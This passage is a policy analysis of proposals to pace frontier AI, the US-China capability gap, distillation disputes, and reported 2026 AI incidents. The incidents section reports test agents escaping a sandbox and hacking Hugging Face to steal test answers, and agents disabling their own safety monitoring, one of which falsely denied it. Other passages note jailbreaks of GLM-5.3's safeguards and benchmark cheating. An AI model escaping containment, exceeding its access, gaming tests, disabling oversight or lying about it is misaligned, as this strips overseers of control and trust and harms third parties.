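Under the agreement-first position, the United States makes a conditional offer and loses nothing if China refuses. Lifland's plan adds a short pause before the offer, which in the worked example lowers the American chance of finishing first from 50% to 45%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China would accept an offer without a pause. To be worthwhile, the pause has to raise that chance to about 12% if the risk of losing control is 50%, and to about 18% if the risk is 10%.

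Pausing first might not raise the chance of an agreement. It might show that Washington means what it says, as Lifland hopes, but it might also weaken the American bargaining position, since Beijing has less reason to make concessions in return for a halt that has already happened. To deal with this, Lifland's plan has the United States threaten to resume, which works only if Beijing believes the threat.

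### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned that their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked only that the American government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI, and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

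The letter had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, including those of staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Leicht and Singer reported that it had nearly 1,400 by mid-September. Among the signatories are Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

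A promise to slow down means little if rivals cannot check it, and Leicht and Singer describe the steps that remain. Companies would have to agree on what pacing means. A standard might limit model capabilities, computing power, or the share of resources used to develop new systems instead of running existing ones. Somebody would have to check compliance, but Singer thinks the science of verification is so new that nobody yet knows what is possible. The government would then have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation, write the standard into law and eventually extend it abroad. Leicht thinks that almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer refused to take part. Trump has shown no interest in pacing, and some people argue that he could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating.

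### Amodei's plan for American companies

On 12 September Amodei published his own plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

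Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) before models became critically powerful, he believes they could greatly reduce the danger. In the earlier arithmetic about slack, this raises the value of a month of early safety work, which strengthens the case for slowing down now.

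Under the plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do for regulators who work on their premises. Companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies.

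The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined a possible federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

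Amodei also proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to help build future frontier models, and a regulator could lengthen this waiting period. This is meant to prevent a chain of models each building the next without human understanding. Lifland supports the waiting period and the outside checks, but would rather cap the computing power companies devote to AI research than decide whether each model is safe enough, since regulators can count chips more easily than they can measure safety.

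Amodei still rejects a halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely separates him from the campaigners more than any disagreement about China does, because someone who thinks nobody can build superintelligence safely has little reason to support building it more slowly.

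### A slowdown no longer than the lead

In the September essay, Amodei also argues that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). Beyond that point, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and if they avoided disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bessent also considers a Chinese lead a grave danger, but he concludes that the United States cannot pause, while Amodei concludes that it can use its lead for safety.

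Amodei's own figures leave little room for a slowdown. American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a paragraph of the November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If China did not slow down, a slowdown within that lead could last a year at most, and a full year would use up the entire lead. The year or two that Amodei hopes for would therefore require a longer lead or a slower China. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic's May policy paper aims for would be long enough.

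Amodei wants the United States to lengthen its lead by ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and improving security at AI companies. He also wants it to seek coordination with China on safety. These aims are in tension. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

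In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that anyone can measure "the lead". One country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, phones and weapons. If a policy uses the lead to limit a slowdown, officials who choose the wrong measure could slow down for too long or not long enough. Bauschard also objects that the military part of the warning, like Anthropic's May paper, assumes that a government can control its AI, although the same essay warns that AI could escape human control.

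Lifland thinks the lead is far too short, however it is measured, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay answers worries about China by pointing to other ways of holding it back, and argues that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This argument works if the precautions needed are modest. If Lifland is right that many years of slowdown are needed, no domestic slowdown that stays within the lead will be enough.

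A single company has less room to slow down than a country. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, its American competitors would probably overtake it before any Chinese company did. In the discussion beneath StanislavKrym's post, one commenter used an example to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when another company does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. The example leaves out how Anthropic's presence affects the speed of other companies. Amodei concedes in the November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which lowers both percentages by an amount nobody has measured.

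### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has also slowed itself down a little. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long initial run that produces a model's basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said that Anthropic wanted higher standards of alignment and security than it had at the time and needed to protect the model's weights better, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

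One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would expose the delay if it were a sham. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would be better able to tell, because they could see the training schedule.

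The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time the delay buys. The group uses a simulation of AI progress in which AI systems take over more and more of the research that produces their successors. Its researchers add a policy to the simulation, see how much later the milestones arrive, and report the median across a wide range of possible outcomes. Lifland gives these results, all with high uncertainty:

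| Policy | Median delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining, while other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout AI's takeover of research | About 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research, and about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months to AI that fully automates AI research, and about 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |

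The six-week delay becomes two or three days largely because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. During the delay, its researchers can keep improving their methods with help from existing models, so a run that starts in January should be better than one that started in November. A waiting period, by contrast, applies to each new model, and slower research on one model also delays the next. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay.

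The estimate measures lost time, so it leaves out the main benefit Amodei claims for the delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay helps even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Because the estimate is small, the delay also barely reduces the United States' lead over China.

The 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up much more of the lead. If it applied only to American companies and China lost no time, it would take about two months off the lead by the time AI could fully automate AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The United States would still be well ahead if it had started with a 12-month lead, but a six-month lead would shrink to 1 to 2.5 months, and Amodei's rule would then leave little room for any further slowdown.

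## Does the danger come mainly from American and allied laboratories?

People who want a ban at home without waiting for China usually assume that the danger comes mainly from the laboratories it would stop. If American companies are much closer than anyone else to a system nobody can control, an American law would by itself remove most of the near-term risk. American companies had the most capable models in December 2026, and the best-documented cases that year of AI systems escaping their operators' control all involved American companies. But Chinese models were only months behind, and Chinese companies disclose much less about their testing. Including allied laboratories hardly changes the comparison, since the leading one, Google DeepMind in London, belongs to an American company.

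### Chips, rankings and months

The gap is widest in compute. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site is one of China's largest. They identified the buildings' cooling units in satellite images and used them to work out how much power the servers could draw. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

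The Chinese site at Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's running record of the site, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), projects growth to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

The national figures are similar to those for a single site. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. An analysis Anthropic quoted in May similarly put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both comparisons count only what the two companies make, so they leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories buy, rent abroad or smuggle. Anthropic also quotes an estimate that if the United States tightened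 its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models nearly disappears on public rankings. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points (Fortune, 2026). In May 2023 the lead was more than 300 points. By the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American answer about 56% of the time, and a 300-point lead means about 85%.

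Bloomberg Intelligence found an average gap of 10% to 15% between American and Chinese models over the year to spring 2026. Its figure fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-run newspaper, put the gap at around 3%.

Government testers, by contrast, measure the lag in months, by finding when an American company released a model about as good as the newest Chinese one. CAISI (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI estimates ability and difficulty from the record of which models solved which tasks, and gives equal weight to each of the five subjects it tests. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute,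 makes similar comparisons of hacking skills. In September, Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), with their own Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

| Chinese model | Who tested it, and on what | American models of similar ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
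| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues, building working attacks | Mythos Preview | About 5 months |

The lag seems to have shrunk, though it may widen again. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported that a Mozilla study put it at four months. On 27 November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls, the state of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs).

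### Why the measures disagree

DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that V4 was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI found that it was eight months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that are easy for leading models. On a public set of difficult science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI does not publish, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

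CAISI's formula accounts for the difficulty of each task. It rated GPT-5.5 460 points above V4, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's. If V4 solves a task 97% of the time, that gap means GPT-5.5 solves it 99.8% of the time, which is barely noticeable. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. A benchmark full of easy questions will therefore show two models as nearly equal even when one is far better at hard tasks. Developers may also train on questions that have been public for a while, and a hidden test removes that advantage.

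Within a week of its release on 16 July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena while costing 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's expected lead of six to twelve months may have disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

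On 23 July the two government institutes published their own tests of the model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best American models were able to run any code they chose on the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which the testers took as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself.

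A country can have a small fraction of its rival's compute and a model only a few months behind. Chips limit how many experiments a laboratory can do, how many customers it can serve and how many agents it can run at once. But a laboratory with few chips can still train one excellent model if it uses them efficiently, and Bloomberg Intelligence thinks Chinese companies do this.

These comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners, so it did not appear on public rankings as other models did. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and that was more capable than anything it sold. In November the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their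 public ones. The American lead may therefore be longer than the testers' figures. Chinese companies may also have better models in reserve, since Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones proprietary, but they have much less compute to spare for prototypes they never intend to sell.

Unreleased models matter most to campaigners worried about loss of control, because a system can escape from a laboratory before it is released.

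### The incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI (2026) had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous things online. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a connection to a server that supplied software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get out. They then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine connected to the internet.

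Once online, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were taking. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the solutions from its main database. They also used an account on each of four other services, one to relay the attack and another to store data. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

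Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff traced the breach to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model, and that agents had worked together for months before they entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. The loss of control was only partial, because Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents detected and stopped the attack. But OpenAI had not asked for the attack and had built an environment meant to prevent it.

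Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had hacked outside parties, the Center for American Progress reported. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

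By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of those agents then falsely denied having done so. These two cases are closer to what campaigners fear, because monitoring is how a company would notice an agent that was out of control.

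### More danger or more disclosure?

No comparable Chinese case is on the public record. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer incidents, or they may have kept them quiet.

An attack on an outside company is hard to hide completely, because the victim may notice. Hugging Face spotted the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an action log of more than 17,000 events, which staff used AI agents to reconstruct. But the public learned whose models were responsible only when OpenAI came forward on 21 July. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the record might have shown an attack by unknown agents, and a Chinese laboratory in the same position might well have kept quiet. When an agent misbehaves without leaving its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it, so nearly all the incidents of that kind on OpenAI's list are public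 because OpenAI chose to publish them.

American disclosure has been patchy too. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's detailed account with OpenAI's update a few days later. The Record noted that the breach raised questions about disclosure standards and whether containment was adequate. OpenAI has at least described its failures at length, and publishing 19 of them makes it look worse than a company that publishes none.

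Disclosure probably doesn't explain everything, though. OpenAI's models escaped by finding unknown flaws and combining them. In July, Kimi K3 could not use any of the 41 browser flaws to take full control of the target, even when testers told it where each flaw was, so the strongest Chinese models of that month would have been less likely to break out of a comparable test. OpenAI also says its models used "a substantial amount of inference compute" looking for a way onto the internet, and a laboratory short of chips can run fewer such searches.

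Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, so differences in capability explain less from then on. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could. If Chinese laboratories test such models with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did, they now run a similar risk. The incidents are therefore fair evidence that American laboratories were more dangerous in the middle of 2026, but weak evidence that they will be in 2027.

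### Chinese laboratories' aims and safety practice

Some Chinese companies also want to build AGI or superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told its cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described AGI as the company's aim. Companies with a small share of the world's AI chips may take years to act on these ambitions, but the ambitions rule out the argument that China has no interest in building what the West would ban.

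Chinese laboratories publish little about safety. According to Anthropic, none of the 13 leading laboratories had disclosed an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks as of 2025. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests in those areas far more often than American frontier models. The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

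Zhipu is a more complicated case. It signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, under which companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Zhipu's own tests, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said Zhipu was the first Chinese laboratory they knew of to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

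The delay lasted two weeks. Zhipu used the time to evaluate the model's safety with its partners and then published the weights under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fasano and colleagues later got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, which did not work against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reason to publicise the weakness, but the American government also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking in its own tests.

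These results concern misuse and have less bearing on loss of control. OpenAI's customer safeguards are much stronger than Zhipu's, but OpenAI turned them off for the test that ended in Hugging Face's database. A Chinese laboratory with lax filters might still contain its internal tests well. Outsiders can't tell, because so few Chinese laboratories publish their evaluations, which leaves little evidence for relying on their caution.

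### The spread of open weights

An open-weight model stays in circulation after its release. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to manipulation than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that anyone running such a model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in compute, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

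In a seven-month investigation, the two committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to trace, because a company can download, modify and rename a model, then build it into another product without saying where it came from. The chairmen compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The committees set out to make a case against Chinese technology, so their account of the risks is not neutral, but nobody seriously disputes that the models are popular.

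The report's warning about crime is more concrete. In late September and early October, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public accounts that the committees cite, the breaches involved an open-source hacking tool developed in China and running on a DeepSeek model. A person chose the targets, so this was misuse rather than loss of control. In areas such as cybersecurity, the committees conclude, the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind "no longer holds".

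Open weights also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems, and Hugging Face used its own open-source models to investigate OpenAI's attack. The supply of open Chinese models may also shrink, since some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies would still keep any models they had already downloaded.

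### What a Western ban would remove, delay and leave alone

An American ban would remove the risk that a system like OpenAI's prototype escapes from an American laboratory, if the law covers such systems. The Sanders-Casar bill would cover them because it prohibits any model that can hack into computers. A ban limited to superintelligence would not have stopped the July test, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were nowhere near outperforming humans at everything. Campaigners for a narrow ban can reasonably cite the incidents as a warning about later systems, but their ban would leave the same companies free to repeat the test.

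A ban would delay other dangers but not remove them. If Chinese laboratories kept working, the most capable models would arrive some months later than they would have from American companies. More powerful open-weight models might also arrive later, to the extent that their developers learn from American work.

A Western ban would leave some risks unchanged. Copies of GLM-5.3 would still be on computers around the world, and attackers like those in South Korea could keep using them. The American bill's ban on possession might lead American companies to stop using Chinese models with a listed ability, but criminals would ignore it. Accidents in Chinese laboratories would be as likely as before, and Western governments would probably learn of them late.

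How much of the total danger an American ban would remove depends on how far China lags behind the United States and how far ahead one looks. The table gives the American share of the total risk, counting from the month American laboratories reach a dangerous level of capability. It assumes that Chinese laboratories reach the same level some months later, and that each country adds the same risk every month once its laboratories get there.

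| Chinese lag | American share over the first year | American share over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60% | 53% |
| 6 months | 67% | 55% |
| 9 months | 80% | 57% |

On these assumptions, most of the danger comes from American laboratories at first, but their share soon falls to little more than half. Risk may also depend on how much compute a country has, because more chips allow more agents and so more chances for one to escape. In that case, an 11-to-1 advantage would put the American share above 90% even if Chinese laboratories did not lag behind. If Chinese laboratories were instead twice as risky per month because they test less, a six-month lag would put the American share at half over the first year and about 38% over three years.

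## Would Chinese progress slow if Western laboratories stopped?

The risk shares in the last table assume that Chinese laboratories will reach a dangerous level a few months after American ones. If they advance mainly by following the American frontier, a ban at home would slow them too and delay dangerous AI far longer than its critics expect. Chinese companies certainly learn from American models on a large scale, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on it, and several of the most confident claims come from parties with a stake in the answer.

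### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller, with developers training a small model to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible answer. The version now in dispute is simpler. A developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to predict them, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* American companies routinely do this with their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

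A laboratory that wanted to distil Anthropic's Claude would go through roughly these steps:

1. Its staff assemble prompts, such as programming tasks in an area where their own model is weak. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert says that this is often the hardest part, and that a set may contain about a million prompts.
2. They send the prompts to Claude through its API, the paid connection that lets other software use the model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so they go through resellers who run thousands of accounts.
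3. They save the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from a bare result.
4. They throw out the poor answers, often using another model as the judge.
5. They train their own model to predict the remaining answers, one fragment of text at a time.
6. They move on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks that a computer can check and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model now learns from its own attempts, so Claude's answers matter much less.

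AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

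A laboratory cannot copy a whole model by training on its outputs, and it still needs plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. On a set of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A Qwen model nearly as large scored 62.1%, one about a fifth of the size scored 49.1%, and the smallest scored 33.8%.

### Other ways to follow the leader

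A laboratory with little compute can also invent better methods or reproduce the leaders' methods, but Epoch AI notes that only invention can put it ahead. Reproduction often requires no secrets. After OpenAI showed with o1 that a model could learn to reason at length, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Knowing that something works helps researchers decide where to spend their time. Chinese laboratories would lose that guidance if the leading American laboratories stopped, and estimates of distillation do not account for this guidance.

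Other methods stay secret until somebody changes jobs. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April 2026 that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence. A researcher can therefore carry it to a new employer without taking any files. Her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) also describes thefts from American companies. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, though Toner does not say whether the hacker had any connection with China. In January 2026 a Chinese national who had worked at Google became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, largely for taking information about Google's chips.

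An American ban would probably lead some Chinese AI researchers in the United States to take their work elsewhere. The vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI suspects that pay is part of the reason, since junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek.

Chinese laboratories also use foreign chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent in overseas data centres. A ban on American training runs would not cut off this supply unless it came with an export ban like the one in Sanders's data-centre bill. It might even increase the supply, because American laboratories would need fewer chips and Nvidia would want other customers.

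### The evidence for dependence

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies from technical traces, some of which led to individual researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which strongly suggests that MiniMax valued the newest American model over the previous one.

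Anthropic concluded that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It gave no figure, and it used the same announcement to argue for chip controls that would hold back its competitors. The numbers of exchanges show how hard each company tried, but they are weak evidence of what it gained. DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges. Zhipu, whose GLM models later came close to American ones at hacking, was not among the companies Anthropic accused.

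Epoch AI tried to estimate how much laboratories gain from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Claude, and about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation lets a laboratory reach similar ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The leading Chinese start-ups have roughly ten times less compute than Anthropic or OpenAI.

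In September the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made the accusation official in a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The agencies added Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun to Anthropic's list and dated the campaigns from late 2024. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The dispute is over whose models a company may distill, so both sides can be right about the technique itself.

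Officials attribute more of China's progress to distillation than the evidence supports. One told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed this and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design, AsiaOne reported. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely. She told senators it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

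### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused the company of building it by covertly distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The White House also alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in Thailand, according to TechNews' *Kimi K3 遭白宮官員點名，蒸餾 Fable 並違規使用 GB300 訓練* (2026).

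AI researchers replied that the officials had offered no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable became publicly available on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. But Fable had also been on sale before the American government forced it off the market in June, so it was available earlier than the joke implies.

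Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, clearly accounts for some of K3's abilities but not close to all of them. Lambert thinks K3 came too soon for Fable to have had any effect. But K3 does seem to have learned from some version of Claude, since one user found that it identifies itself as Claude about one time in ten, a kind of habit that models pick up in step 5.

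Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, made the only numerical breakdown of K3's sources, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Leech was trying to explain why K3 scored so unexpectedly well on benchmarks:

| Source of K3's outsized benchmark gains | Leech's guess |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at the benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, which generalises only shallowly | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting the way tests are scored | 20% |
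| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that American laboratories did not already have | 10% |
| Hidden gains that carry over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Of the 15 points for Claude, 3 come from imitating its answers. Another 5 come from data that Moonshot generated and frontier models graded, and 7 come from producing many answers and keeping those that frontier models judged best. So Claude may have helped Moonshot more by judging answers than by supplying answers to imitate.

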